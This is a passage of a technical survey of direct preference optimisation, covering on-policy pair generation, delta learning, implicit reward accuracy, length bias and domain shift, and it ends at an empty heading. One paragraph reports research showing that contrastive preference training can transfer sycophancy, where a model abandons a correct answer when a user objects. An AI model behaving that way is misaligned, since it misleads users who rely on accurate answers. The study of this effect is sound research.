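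To test CPO, Yang and colleagues deliberately damaged the reference policy by running SFT on rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the dataset, then trained on the remaining pairs. DPO's length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0%, while CPO's were 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3%. DPO also left more pairs in the undesirable region. But SFT on bad answers harms a model in other ways too. With the undamaged model, replacing every negative δ₀ with zero gave a win rate of only 23.9%, against 34.0% for CPO, so much of CPO's benefit may come from its larger margins in general rather than from correcting negative starting points.

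### Generating new pairs during training

On-policy DPO avoids the initial mismatch by taking the responses from the model being trained. It repeats four steps:

1. The current policy writes several answers to each prompt.
2. A judge, which may be a person, a reward model, another language model or a program, scores or compares them.
3. The better and worse answers form preference pairs.
4. A DPO update on these pairs produces the policy for the next round.

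In online DPO, a round may be a single batch of prompts, whereas iterative DPO builds a large dataset in each round and completes a training run on it. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares ways of choosing pairs for online DPO under a fixed labelling budget and finds little advantage over choosing at random.

Some versions keep the original reference policy, while others, including Xu and colleagues', replace it with the latest policy after each round. Replacing it weakens the overall restraint as the number of rounds grows. If every round reached its optimum for the same reward r, each would multiply an output's relative probability by exp(r/β), so four rounds at β = 0.1 would give the same policy as one round at β = 0.025. More rounds also give the policy more opportunities to exploit the judge's mistakes.

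*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), a Google DeepMind paper, reports that online methods clearly outperform offline ones. In its experiments, neither poor coverage nor poor-quality responses in the offline data explained the gap by itself. Policies trained offline were better at classifying pairs than policies trained online, but worse at writing answers. He et al. later found a similar split within DPO.

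### Models that learn more from other models' answers

*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that whether on-policy sampling works better depends on the model. The paper also cites a 2024 study by Tajwar and colleagues as further evidence that on-policy sampling generally works better in practice. Sun, Li and colleagues gave three models two rounds of DPO. Each round used either the responses in UltraFeedback (off-policy) or responses the model had just written (on-policy). The same small preference model, PairRM, labelled both kinds, which removes the difference in feedback that complicates Xu and colleagues' results. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

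| Training data | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Zephyr 7B (SFT) | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Off-policy | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| On-policy | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Off-policy, then off-policy | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Off-policy, then on-policy | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| On-policy, then off-policy | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| On-policy, then on-policy | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

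Llama 3 always gained more from training on its own answers than on UltraFeedback, while the reverse was true for Phi-2. Zephyr did best when it trained on UltraFeedback first and then on its own answers. Sun and colleagues explain these results with two stages. In the first, the model is weak and rarely writes a good answer, so comparing its own attempts teaches it little about what people want, and it needs varied examples from elsewhere. In the second, the model already writes fairly good answers and benefits from comparisons between them.

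Sun and colleagues also trained Zephyr on answers from Llama 3, which were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied, to separate the effects of the data's quality and variety from the effect of which model wrote it. In the first round, Llama 3's answers raised the win rate by 5.4 percentage points, about as much as Zephyr's own answers did, while UltraFeedback raised it by 12.7. After a first round on UltraFeedback, a second round on Llama 3's answers added 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for more UltraFeedback data and 12.5 for Zephyr's own answers. The type of data therefore mattered even when another model had written it, but Zephyr's own answers still had an advantage in the second round.

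Sun and colleagues turn this into a test. For each prompt, a preference model compares two of the policy's answers with two from the outside dataset. If the policy's answers win more than half of the comparisons, the developer should train on them, and otherwise on the outside data. Llama 3's answers won 62% of the time, Zephyr's 40% and Phi-2's 23%. After one round of training on UltraFeedback, Zephyr's answers won 66% of the time. The test picked the better data source in eight of the nine cases in the table.

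These results come from a single chat benchmark, and Phi-2's scores barely changed with either kind of data. On-policy data can also sharply lower scores with a related loss, SLiC. When Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment with SLiC, Llama 3 reached 28.9% after an off-policy round and then fell to 12.7% after an on-policy round.

### Learning from the gap between two models

Responses from another model may be useful even when they are no better than the policy's own. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two responses, even if neither is good enough to imitate.

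Their clearest demonstration uses formatting. Llama 3.2 3B wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4. DPO with three-heading answers preferred to two-heading ones raised it to 81.1, and the model made nearly every word a new heading. The policy had learned from the pairs to write more headings, and it wrote far more than any answer in the data contained.

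The same effect can improve general ability. Geng and colleagues took the 8-billion-parameter SFT model from the Tülu 3 pipeline and built preference pairs without a judge, always treating Qwen 2.5 3B's answer as preferred and Qwen 2.5 1.5B's as rejected. DPO on these pairs raised the model's average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, slightly above the 63.0 achieved with Tülu 3's own preference data, which relied on much larger models and GPT-4o's judgements. Qwen 2.5 3B itself averaged only 57.5, about the same as the SFT model before DPO.

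They prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, in which each model is a vector and its accuracy depends on its angle to the correct vector. Write a₀, a⁺ and a⁻ for the cosines of these angles for the student, the stronger teacher and the weaker teacher. The student can improve if

(a⁺ − a⁻)(1 − a₀²) > a₀ · s

where s measures how far the difference between the teachers points in the direction of the student's existing errors. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors are nearly perpendicular, so s is usually small. Errors that the teachers share cancel out when one vector is subtracted from the other. Training must still stop in time, before the teachers' remaining errors outweigh the useful signal.

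A quality gap alone is not enough, however. Across 21 pairings of Qwen 2.5 models, results improved with the gap until it reached about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Training the student to prefer the 72-billion-parameter model's answers to those of the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made it worse. Both answers in these pairs became less likely during training, and Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO was suppressing answers better than the student's own.

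A more general risk follows from the loss. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* points out that if model C writes every preferred response and model R every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is log [p_C(y | x) / p_R(y | x)]. Substituting this into the RLHF solution gives

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · [p_C(y | x) / p_R(y | x)]^(1/β)

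At β = 0.1, the ratio is raised to the tenth power. If C writes one output twice as often as R, and both write another equally often, the first output's probability relative to the second increases by a factor of about 1,000. Real training doesn't reach this optimum, but it moves the model towards whatever C does more often than R, including undesirable behaviour.

Sycophancy is one such habit. Qwen3-32B was 22.5 times as likely as Qwen3-0.6B to abandon a correct answer when the user objected. Training the OLMo 3 7B SFT model to prefer the larger model's responses raised the rate at which it did this from 12% to 35%, even though the data contained no overt examples of the behaviour. Reversing the labels lowered the rate to 0.6%. IPO and five other losses that use both preferred and rejected responses had at least as large an effect as DPO, whereas SFT on the preferred responses produced less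 than half the increase. The weakness therefore lies in learning from the contrast between preferred and rejected responses, and IPO's finite target does not prevent it.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how easily an irrelevant feature can reveal the label. If the preferred writer shows the feature with probability p⁺ and the rejected writer with probability p⁻, a classifier that sees only this feature has an accuracy of

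1/2 + |p⁺ − p⁻| / 2

If one model uses bold text in 80% of its answers and the other in 30%, bold text alone identifies the preferred response 75% of the time. For one pair of models, a simple classifier given only formatting features perfectly separated the two models' answers to mathematics problems.

Curci and colleagues then replaced the responses in OLMo 2's preference data with pairs from two fixed models. The original data, written by many models and ranked by a judge, raised the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 SFT model's average score by 4.8 percentage points. The two-model datasets lowered it by 0.1 points on average. This conflicts with Geng and colleagues, who matched the results of OLMo 2's original data when they trained its 7-billion-parameter model. One possible reason is that Geng and colleagues used the pairing that had worked best in their earlier tests, whereas Curci and colleagues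 averaged over several pairings.

When Curci and colleagues used nine writers instead of two, still without a judge, results improved for three of the four models they tested. For Gemma 2 2B, the average gain rose from 0.8 to 2.0 percentage points, still well below the gain from judged data. Greater variety seems to help, although the nine-writer dataset also used a different rule for deciding which writer was better.

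### How recent recipes choose their pairs

OLMo 3's chat model combines both approaches. Its developers used 125,000 pairs in which Qwen3-32B's response was preferred to Qwen3-0.6B's, another 125,000 in which GPT-4.1 judged responses from a pool of 23 models, and 10,000 pairs of longer conversations. Qwen3-32B is much larger than the 7-billion-parameter student, so OLMo 3 relies on a quality gap but does not test the stronger claim that weak responses suffice. For the separate reasoning model, *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning gave larger gains after DPO than directly after SFT.

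*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its subnetworks. The model was trained on OLMo 3's reasoning pairs, which again contrast responses from Qwen3-32B with responses from Qwen3-0.6B. At first, DPO made the model less accurate than it had been after SFT, though the same recipe caused no such drop in a conventional model. The developers fixed the problem by turning off the mechanisms that balance load between the subnetworks. A decline after DPO can therefore come from the training set-up even when the pairs are sound.

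Other developers use the model's own outputs for at least one side of the pair. In *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), a reward model scores sampled responses for writing tasks, and people construct and label the pairs for instruction following. For safety, the developers compared human-written refusals with refusals that the SFT model produced when a system prompt told it to refuse, and chose the model's own. Both sides of each safety pair then come from the same model, so differences in style reveal less about which response is preferred.

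When answers are easy to check, the student can write both responses in a pair, and no learned judge is needed. *Q-Reflector* (2026) trains a model to check the results of actions on a computer screen. The student writes five responses to each example, and each pair contains one response with the correct verdict and one with the wrong verdict. This produced 559 pairs from 880 examples. A response with the correct verdict may still contain a faulty explanation, which the pairing would reward.

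*Deep-Reporter* (2026), which trains models to research and write long illustrated reports, instead pairs 8,000 human-curated examples with the model's own attempts. The final DPO loss was 0.024, which corresponds to a margin of about 3.7 on a single pair. Large quality differences could explain such a low loss, but so could a consistent difference in style between the curated examples and the model's attempts.

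## How well DPO's implicit reward judges unfamiliar text

A model trained with DPO can both write and judge responses. A developer can compare two responses to a prompt by picking the one with the higher implicit reward. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs on which this choice matches the label.

The implicit reward measures change from the reference policy, so the policy may be more likely to write the lower-ranked of two responses. If training triples the probability of a rare response and doubles that of a common one, the implicit reward is higher for the rare response, but the policy still writes the common one more often.

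Ranking accuracy is still evidence about what the policy has learned. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) proves that a DPO policy is the best solution to the KL-penalised RLHF problem when its own implicit reward serves as the reward. So if the implicit reward overrates a certain kind of text, the policy will tend to produce too much of it. However, the policy usually didn't write the test pairs, so they may not contain the mistakes it would make. In the experiments by He and colleagues, accuracy on such pairs kept rising while the win rate fell. Accuracy matters more directly when developers use the implicit reward to label new pairs, as some do in iterative DPO.

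### Testing on five unfamiliar datasets

Lin and colleagues trained implicit and explicit reward models on the same preference pairs, starting from the same three language models. Each run used one of three datasets: HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback or Chatbot Arena, in which users compare answers from two chatbots. They tested each model on held-out pairs from its own dataset and on five other datasets, which included summaries of Reddit posts and answers to questions. The table shows the average accuracy over three random seeds, with the five unfamiliar datasets combined.

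| Model | Training data | Implicit, familiar | Explicit, familiar | Implicit, unfamiliar | Explicit, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Arena | 74.6% | 75.3% | 59.2% | 62.2% |
| Gemma 2B | HH-RLHF | 70.8% | 70.8% | 59.7% | 64.1% |
| Gemma 2B | UltraFeedback | 74.8% | 77.5% | 62.0% | 65.6% |
| Gemma 7B | Arena | 81.2% | 79.1% | 64.3% | 65.3% |
| Gemma 7B | HH-RLHF | 75.3% | 71.7% | 66.3% | 68.3% |
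| Gemma 7B | UltraFeedback | 79.9% | 82.5% | 67.7% | 69.0% |
| Mistral 7B | Arena | 81.1% | 78.8% | 62.6% | 64.6% |
| Mistral 7B | HH-RLHF | 70.7% | 72.3% | 63.2% | 68.1% |
| Mistral 7B | UltraFeedback | 81.7% | 81.6% | 66.4% | 69.2% |

The explicit reward model beat DPO's implicit reward in 52% of comparisons on familiar data and in more than 90% on unfamiliar data. Lin and colleagues report that the implicit reward's accuracy fell by an average of 3 percentage points under distribution shift, and by 7 at most.

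When the data changed, average accuracy over the nine rows fell from 76.7% to 63.5% for the implicit reward and from 76.6% to 66.3% for the explicit reward. These are drops of about 13 and 10 points, and only the 3-point difference between them counts against DPO in particular.

The 90% figure also hides some exceptions, probably because it counts averages over the five unfamiliar datasets. In Lin and colleagues' separate results for each dataset with Gemma 2B, the implicit reward was more accurate in 4 of the 15 transfers. After training on Arena, for example, it was about 1 point more accurate on both UltraFeedback and Nectar, another dataset of chat answers.

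These tests change the prompts, responses and annotators together. Lin and colleagues studied one shift at a time. For a shift mainly in prompts, they trained Gemma 2B on Reddit summaries and tested it on news summaries labelled by the same group of annotators. For a shift in responses, they used the new Llama 3 answers to UltraFeedback's prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge. The implicit reward was less accurate than the explicit one under both shifts.

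They also tested whether the difference affects training. Gemma 2B's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 5.9% to 10.1% after DPO on UltraFeedback. Two rounds of iterative DPO on new prompts then raised it to 13.86% with pairs selected using the explicit reward model, and to 11.13% with pairs selected using the implicit reward. The extra rounds therefore added about 3.8 points with the explicit model and about 1 point with the implicit reward, though this was a single small model on one benchmark.

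Later comparisons found similar results but were less controlled. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of varied preferences, the implicit reward of the DPO-trained Tülu 3 8B was 55.4% accurate, while four explicit reward models of similar size scored between 61.9% and 70.0%. Those models had different training data, so DPO may not be the cause of the difference. Accuracy can also depend on the DPO variant. Im and colleagues tested several variants on UltraFeedback and two unfamiliar datasets, and accuracy dropped most for DPO with an SFT term and for DPO-Positive. Both methods help keep the preferred response's likelihood from falling, so preventing likelihood displacement does not guarantee a more accurate implicit reward.

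### The same meaning in different words

The two kinds of reward model can share a network, a dataset and a loss, and differ only in how they compute the score. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that this difference makes the implicit reward depend more on the particular words in a response.

An explicit reward model turns the prompt and the whole response into an internal representation h(x, y), and the reward is its dot product with a trained vector u. Suppose that training changes only u. One gradient step on a pair then changes the reward of an unseen response y′ to a prompt x′ by

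η · g · h(x′, y′) · [h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻)]

where η is the learning rate and g is the probability the model currently gives to the wrong ordering. The words of y′ matter only through its representation. If the network represents "Sure" much as it represents "Yes", training the model to prefer "Yes" to "No" also raises the reward for "Sure".

The implicit reward is computed from the probabilities of individual tokens. Suppose again that the internal representations stay fixed and training changes only the token vectors that turn them into scores. A step that favours "Yes" over "No" then raises the score of "Yes", lowers that of "No" and leaves all other scores unchanged. If the probabilities start at 0.5 for "Yes", 0.35 for "Sure", 0.1 for "No" and 0.05 for "Never", raising the score of "Yes" by 0.1 and lowering that of "No" by 0.1 reduces the probabilities of "Sure" and "Never" by the same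 proportion, about 4%. The implicit rewards of "Sure" and "Never" therefore fall equally, so they don't show which of the two is better.

Razin and colleagues prove the general result for one-token responses. However long training lasts, the implicit reward's accuracy on pairs of unseen tokens stays at exactly 50%, while an explicit reward model can rank them correctly if its representations separate good responses from bad ones. The proof assumes that the representations stay fixed. *Unintentional Unalignment*, which has the same first author, assumes instead that only the representations change, so an unseen token gains or loses probability according to its similarity to the trained ones. Real training changes both the representations and the other weights, so experiments are needed to show which effect dominates.

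For longer responses, the change in implicit reward is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the unseen response and one from a training response. Each term multiplies the similarity of the two tokens' contexts by a coefficient between −2 and 2. When the training response is the preferred one, the coefficient is positive for identical tokens. It is often negative for different tokens that would each have been likely in the other's place, such as synonyms. Training on one wording can therefore lower the reward of another wording with the same meaning.

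To test this, Razin and colleagues wrote four responses that agree with a statement and four that disagree. They trained four small language models to prefer agreement across many statements, then paraphrased the responses. With the original wording, the explicit and implicit reward models were both 100% accurate, even on new statements. With the paraphrases, the explicit models were still 100% accurate, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time. They reversed nearly every pair, as the negative coefficients would suggest. The test is extreme, because eight fixed responses are easy to memorise, but it shows that an implicit reward can stay accurate under a prompt shift and fail under a response shift.

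### New wording and new subjects

Razin and colleagues then used ordinary preference data and six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. To test new wording, they had GPT-4.1 paraphrase UltraFeedback's test responses or translate them into French or Spanish. To test new subjects, they used mathematics and programming problems. They also reversed the experiment, training on RewardMATH, a set of correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems.

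| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrases and translations | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Held-out RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Other mathematics solutions | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | UltraFeedback versions and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

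The fifth row supports the theory most clearly. On mathematics solutions from another source, the explicit models kept their accuracy, while the implicit ones fell almost to chance.

The results on paraphrases and translations are weaker evidence. Accuracy fell by 8.7 points for the explicit models and 4.4 for the implicit ones, so the implicit reward had the smaller generalisation gap. It was less accurate on the new wording because it was already much less accurate on the original test set. Razin and colleagues explain that lower initial accuracy in the same way, arguing that held-out responses resemble the training responses in meaning but use different words.

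In the third row, contrary to the usual pattern, the implicit reward was 10 points more accurate than the explicit one on mathematics and code after training on UltraFeedback. Razin and colleagues do not identify a cause, but they suggest that factors other than token cues also affect how reward models generalise.

Lin and colleagues and Razin and colleagues disagree partly because they mean different things by unfamiliar data. Lin and colleagues mostly moved between datasets of chat answers and summaries, which differ largely in who wrote the responses and how. Razin and colleagues changed the subject matter.

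But this does not explain everything. Lin and colleagues also tested Gemma 2B on RewardBench, a collection of test pairs that includes reasoning problems. On those problems, the implicit reward did better than the explicit one after training on Arena (73.6% against 62.0%) but worse after training on UltraFeedback (71.7% against 83.0%). Razin and colleagues also trained on UltraFeedback, but found that the implicit reward did better on similar problems. The implicit scores in the two studies are almost equal, so the results differ mainly in how well the explicit models did. Differences in the starting models, training settings or mix of problems could explain this.

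The evidence therefore favours explicit reward models when the wording changes within a familiar kind of task, but is mixed when the subject changes. Even on mathematics and code, explicit models separated the two responses by a wider margin relative to the overall spread of their rewards. Accuracy does not measure this margin, but Razin and colleagues cite earlier work showing that wider margins help reinforcement learning.

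Two further experiments each ruled out another explanation for the difference in accuracy. Training explicit reward models on the representation at every token, not just the last, did not remove the difference, and neither did dropping the reference policy from the implicit reward.

### Length as a surface cue

A superficial cue such as length can affect what a policy writes. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on HH-RLHF and on Reddit summaries. Preferred responses were only slightly longer than rejected ones, averaging 80 tokens against 76 in HH-RLHF and 38 against 35 in the summaries. After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long as either kind of response, and many were longer than almost anything in the data. Smaller values of β produced longer answers.

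The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the recorded responses, but length explained between 30% and 46% of its variance on the policy's own answers. Park and colleagues conclude that the length bias appears mainly outside the training distribution, so a test on held-out pairs would miss it.

Some of this correlation with length is automatic, however. The implicit reward sums the log-ratios of the tokens. For tokens sampled from the policy, the average log-ratio is a KL divergence, which cannot be negative, so the sum tends to grow with length whatever the policy has learned. The doubled length of the answers is better evidence of a bias.

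Their correction subtracts a penalty of α per token from the reward before deriving the DPO loss. Solving for the original reward then gives an extra term α|y|, where |y| is the number of tokens, and the loss becomes

−log σ( β [r⁺ − r⁻] + α [|y⁺| − |y⁻|] )

with r⁺ and r⁻ again standing for the two log-ratios. If the preferred response is longer, length already accounts for part of the preference, and the policy has less to learn from the pair. With α = 0.01, a preferred response that is 50 tokens longer adds 0.5 to the margin, which reduces the strength of the first update from 0.50 to 0.38. If the preferred response is 50 tokens shorter, the strength rises to 0.62.

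The corrected models wrote answers only a little longer than the SFT model's. At the same β, GPT-4 rated their answers about as highly as ordinary DPO's, although it tends to rate long answers higher. Ordinary DPO produced equally short answers only with a β of 0.5, and its win rates were then lower than the corrected models' by close to 20% on HH-RLHF and 15% on summaries.

Length may also explain why DPO's quality often peaks early. In a run on HH-RLHF, answers almost doubled in length within the first tenth of an epoch, and the win rate did not rise after that. With the length correction, the win rate kept improving for two epochs and finished above ordinary DPO's, with less than 40% of its KL divergence. Park and colleagues suggest that ordinary DPO learns length first because it is an easy cue, and then fails to learn subtler ones.

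Park and colleagues' results do not show that DPO has a worse length problem than RLHF, because RLHF also makes models long-winded and they did not compare the two methods. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), however, argues that DPO's optimisation is sensitive to length, beyond any bias in the labels. Its method, which changes how the loss computes a response's likelihood, made answers 10% to 40% shorter and improved their quality.

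Both corrections require developers to know which cue to remove. *Reward Bias Substitution* warns that correcting one bias can redirect optimisation towards others. It extends this argument to DPO by treating the implicit reward as the imperfect score being optimised.

### Is judging easier than writing?

A common explanation for the implicit reward's weakness is that a DPO model must both recognise and generate good answers, while an explicit reward model only has to recognise them. Generating a good answer can be much harder than recognising one, and researchers call this difference the generation-verification gap.

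Razin and colleagues show that the explanation fails for ranking accuracy. They prove that the implicit reward of every correct answer can exceed that of every incorrect one by δ even if the policy's chance of writing a correct answer is at most exp(δ/β) times the reference policy's. With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, this factor is again about 22,000. If the reference policy writes a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, a policy that ranks answers perfectly might still write one only about once in 45 million.

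One experiment used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding a valid one is hard in general. The experiment trained Pythia 1B on 1,000 networks of ten points, pairing a valid route with an invalid one for each. On new networks, the implicit reward was 99.3% accurate and the explicit reward 98.0%, but the DPO policy wrote no valid routes.

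Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, use the generation-verification gap to explain why RLHF often produces better policies than DPO. They first prove that the two methods give the same policy under ideal conditions, where the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of rewards, that set includes the optimum, and training finds it. Turning preference data into a reward model can only lose information, and sampling from the policy adds no new information about what people prefer.

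One proposed explanation is that a simple reward model is easier to learn from finite data than a complicated policy, even when both use the same type of network. RLHF first learns a simple reward and then searches only the policies that are optimal for it, whereas DPO searches the whole space of policies directly.

Swamy and colleagues used the DPO loss for both online and offline training in their experiments on Reddit summaries, to rule out a difference in optimisers as an explanation for their results. They found evidence against several rival explanations, including that online training keeps the policy closer to the reference policy. They consider their hypothesis the best supported of those they examined, but not proven.

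The two papers are compatible. Razin and colleagues accept that the gap may explain differences between trained policies, but not that it explains why implicit rewards rank answers less accurately.

### When the models are too limited

In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) study what happens when the ideal conditions do not hold. They assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and compare policies by their true reward minus the KL penalty.

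| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the optimum** | RLHF and DPO are equal | DPO is at least as good |
| **Policy cannot** | RLHF is at least as good | Either may be better |

With a correct reward, RLHF searches for the best policy the network can represent. DPO looks for the policy whose implicit reward best predicts the labels, which may be a different policy. Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO, which collects new pairs during training, does not always close this gap. If the reward model is the main limitation, DPO has the advantage because it does not use one. When the reward model and the policy are limited in exactly the same way, RLHF and ordinary DPO perform equally well, but online DPO can outperform them.

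Shi and colleagues expect a policy to be more limited than a reward model when both use networks of the same size. A reward model scores a finished response, but a policy must choose each token according to how good the likely continuations are, so it has to combine the reward with the reference policy's tendencies.

DPO can also need more data than an explicit reward model. Suppose a response has d features, only k of which affect its reward, and both methods train on n preference pairs. In a two-token example, Shi and colleagues prove that the explicit model's squared error can shrink in proportion to k log d / n, while DPO's shrinks only as d/n. With d = 1,000 and k = 50, the explicit model's error would be about a third of DPO's, ignoring constants.

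The faster rate requires searching over subsets of features, which becomes impractical as d grows. For a method that runs efficiently, the guarantee is √(k log d / n), which is weaker than DPO's with more than about 2,900 pairs in this example. Razin and colleagues also object that the proof relies on unusual reward models and a method tailored to one reward.

Experiments with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) matched the main predictions. Shi and colleagues treated an existing harmlessness-scoring model as the true reward. When they froze the first half of the policy's layers and used the true reward, RLHF beat online DPO. Online DPO did better when they left the policy unrestricted but trained only the last part of the reward model. In a separate test with 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs, explicit reward models made better use of small datasets than DPO did.

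*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows how a limited policy can make DPO harmful even with unlimited data. In its example, outputs A, B and C have rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has one adjustable number, θ, and gives A, B and C probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1, so making A more likely always makes B less likely.

Suppose β is 1 and nearly all the pairs compare A with C. People prefer A 73% of the time, and DPO matches this by setting θ to 1, which makes the best output, B, the least likely. If most pairs compare A with B instead, θ moves in the right direction.

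| Policy | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| DPO, mostly A against C | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.85 |
| DPO, mostly A against B | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 1.20 |
| RLHF with the true reward | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 1.42 |

The labels are consistent with the true rewards in both cases, and only the mix of pairs differs. The reference policy produces each output a third of the time, so it has global coverage. Global coverage, which Song and colleagues showed DPO may need, therefore does not guarantee a good policy.

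The example relies on a policy far too simple to fit the data. Large language models can often fit every recorded pair, as Zephyr did, so this kind of conflict may be much milder in practice. But they still cannot set the probability of every response independently, so a change that fits the recorded pairs may also have unintended effects on the probabilities of other responses.

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable offset to the implicit reward of each training response. The offsets account for preferences that the policy cannot express, and a penalty discourages offsets that would change which way RLHF moves the policy. In the example, A and B must therefore have the same offset. Offsets of 1.5 for A and B and 0 for C let θ = −0.5 reproduce all three true preferences, so the result no longer depends on which pairs are most common. The result matches RLHF's solution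 only when β is large. At β = 1, its average reward is 1.20, compared with RLHF's 1.42.

In one experiment, language models were trained on UltraFeedback and then tested on how often they scored the preferred response in RewardBench 2 above the rejected one. Relative to the untrained model, DPO improved Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 14% and AuxDPO by 32%. For Qwen3 0.6B, DPO lowered accuracy by 8%, while AuxDPO raised it by 18%. AuxDPO also beat IPO and DPO-Positive, but the tests had no RLHF baseline, so it is unclear how much of the gap between DPO and RLHF AuxDPO closes.

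## How DPO-trained language models perform in new domains

In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues ran the first test of how well a DPO-trained model writes in a new domain. They trained the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J to summarise Reddit posts, once with DPO and once with PPO. Both versions then summarised news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and GPT-4 compared their summaries with the dataset's reference summaries. At a sampling temperature of 0, where a model always picks its most likely next token, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summary to the reference 36% of the time and PPO's 26% of the time. At a temperature of 0.25, the win rates were 31% for DPO and 23% for PPO.

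On Reddit posts, the best win rates had been about 61% for DPO and 57% for PPO. In the new domain, DPO's win rate therefore fell by about 25 percentage points and PPO's by about 31, even though PPO had also trained on extra unlabelled Reddit prompts. Rafailov and colleagues called this initial evidence that DPO can generalise about as well as PPO. The evidence comes from only one new domain and one version of PPO, and Xu and colleagues later found that PPO's results vary a lot with its configuration.

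### The same test with more methods

In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) repeated the Reddit-to-news test with Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B. They compared SFT, DPO, PPO and GRPO with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from single outputs labelled desirable or undesirable, and odds-ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which adds a preference term to SFT and needs no reference policy. They used GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, to judge each summary against the reference summary.

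The table shows the win rates for Llama when all the training data came from Reddit. The three preference methods started from the SFT model.

| Training | Reddit posts | News articles | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.97% | 15.96% | 29.01 |
| SFT | 59.57% | 36.07% | 23.50 |
| DPO | 89.87% | 58.09% | 31.78 |
| GRPO | 62.57% | 58.78% | 3.79 |
| PPO | 44.30% | 59.69% | −15.39 |

After training on Reddit preferences, DPO's win rate on news was within 2 points of GRPO's and PPO's, and 22 points above that of the SFT model it started from. Most of what DPO learned from Reddit also helped with news. Karouzos and colleagues nevertheless conclude that DPO and other offline methods are "highly brittle under domain shift". DPO does have the largest gap between Reddit and news in the table, about eight times GRPO's, but mainly because it did far better than GRPO and PPO on Reddit.

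The untrained model's win rate was already 29 points lower on news than on Reddit. One likely reason is that the reference summaries differ between the two domains, so the same win rate may be harder to achieve on news. Compared with the untrained model, DPO raised the win rate by 45 points on Reddit and 42 on news, which added less than 3 points to the gap.

PPO's win rate on Reddit fell 15 points below the SFT model's, so its negative gap doesn't show that it is unusually robust either. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the low win rate partly to unstable training that made the model forget the source domain.

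DPO's advantage is clearer when the SFT stage includes examples from both domains. The preference data in the next table still came only from Reddit.

| Training after mixed SFT | Llama, Reddit | Llama, news | OLMo, Reddit | OLMo, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 87.7% | 68.5% | 87.8% | 66.9% |
| GRPO | 67.9% | 60.7% | 72.5% | 55.9% |
| PPO | 62.5% | 58.1% | 46.3% | 42.9% |

DPO had the largest gap with both models but also the highest win rate on news. A developer choosing a model to summarise news would therefore pick DPO here, but would pick PPO if they looked only at the gap.

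The size of the gap also depends on the model. When OLMo 3 was trained only on Reddit data, DPO did about 1 point better on news than on Reddit, while PPO had a gap of 6.5 points and GRPO had one of 8.3. Other offline methods can also produce large gaps. Llama's gap was 38.0 points with KTO and no SFT stage, and 25.7 with ORPO.

The SFT stage had a large effect on how well DPO transferred. Without it, Llama's win rate after DPO was 85.2% on Reddit but 38.3% on news. SFT on news followed by DPO on Reddit preferences gave 67.8% on Reddit and 56.8% on news. Adding a round of SFT on Reddit between those two stages raised the win rates to 91.9% and 65.6%. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the extra round brings the model back to the source distribution before DPO, which would reduce the mismatch between the reference policy and the preference pairs.

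All the models were fairly small, and the researchers trained low-rank adapters, small add-ons to the network, instead of all the weights. They used one set of hyperparameters for each method and evaluated only the final checkpoint. The quality of DPO-trained models often peaks early in training and then declines, so stopping sooner might have given different results. The tests were in English, and each covered transfer in only one direction.

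### Cooking questions and violent requests

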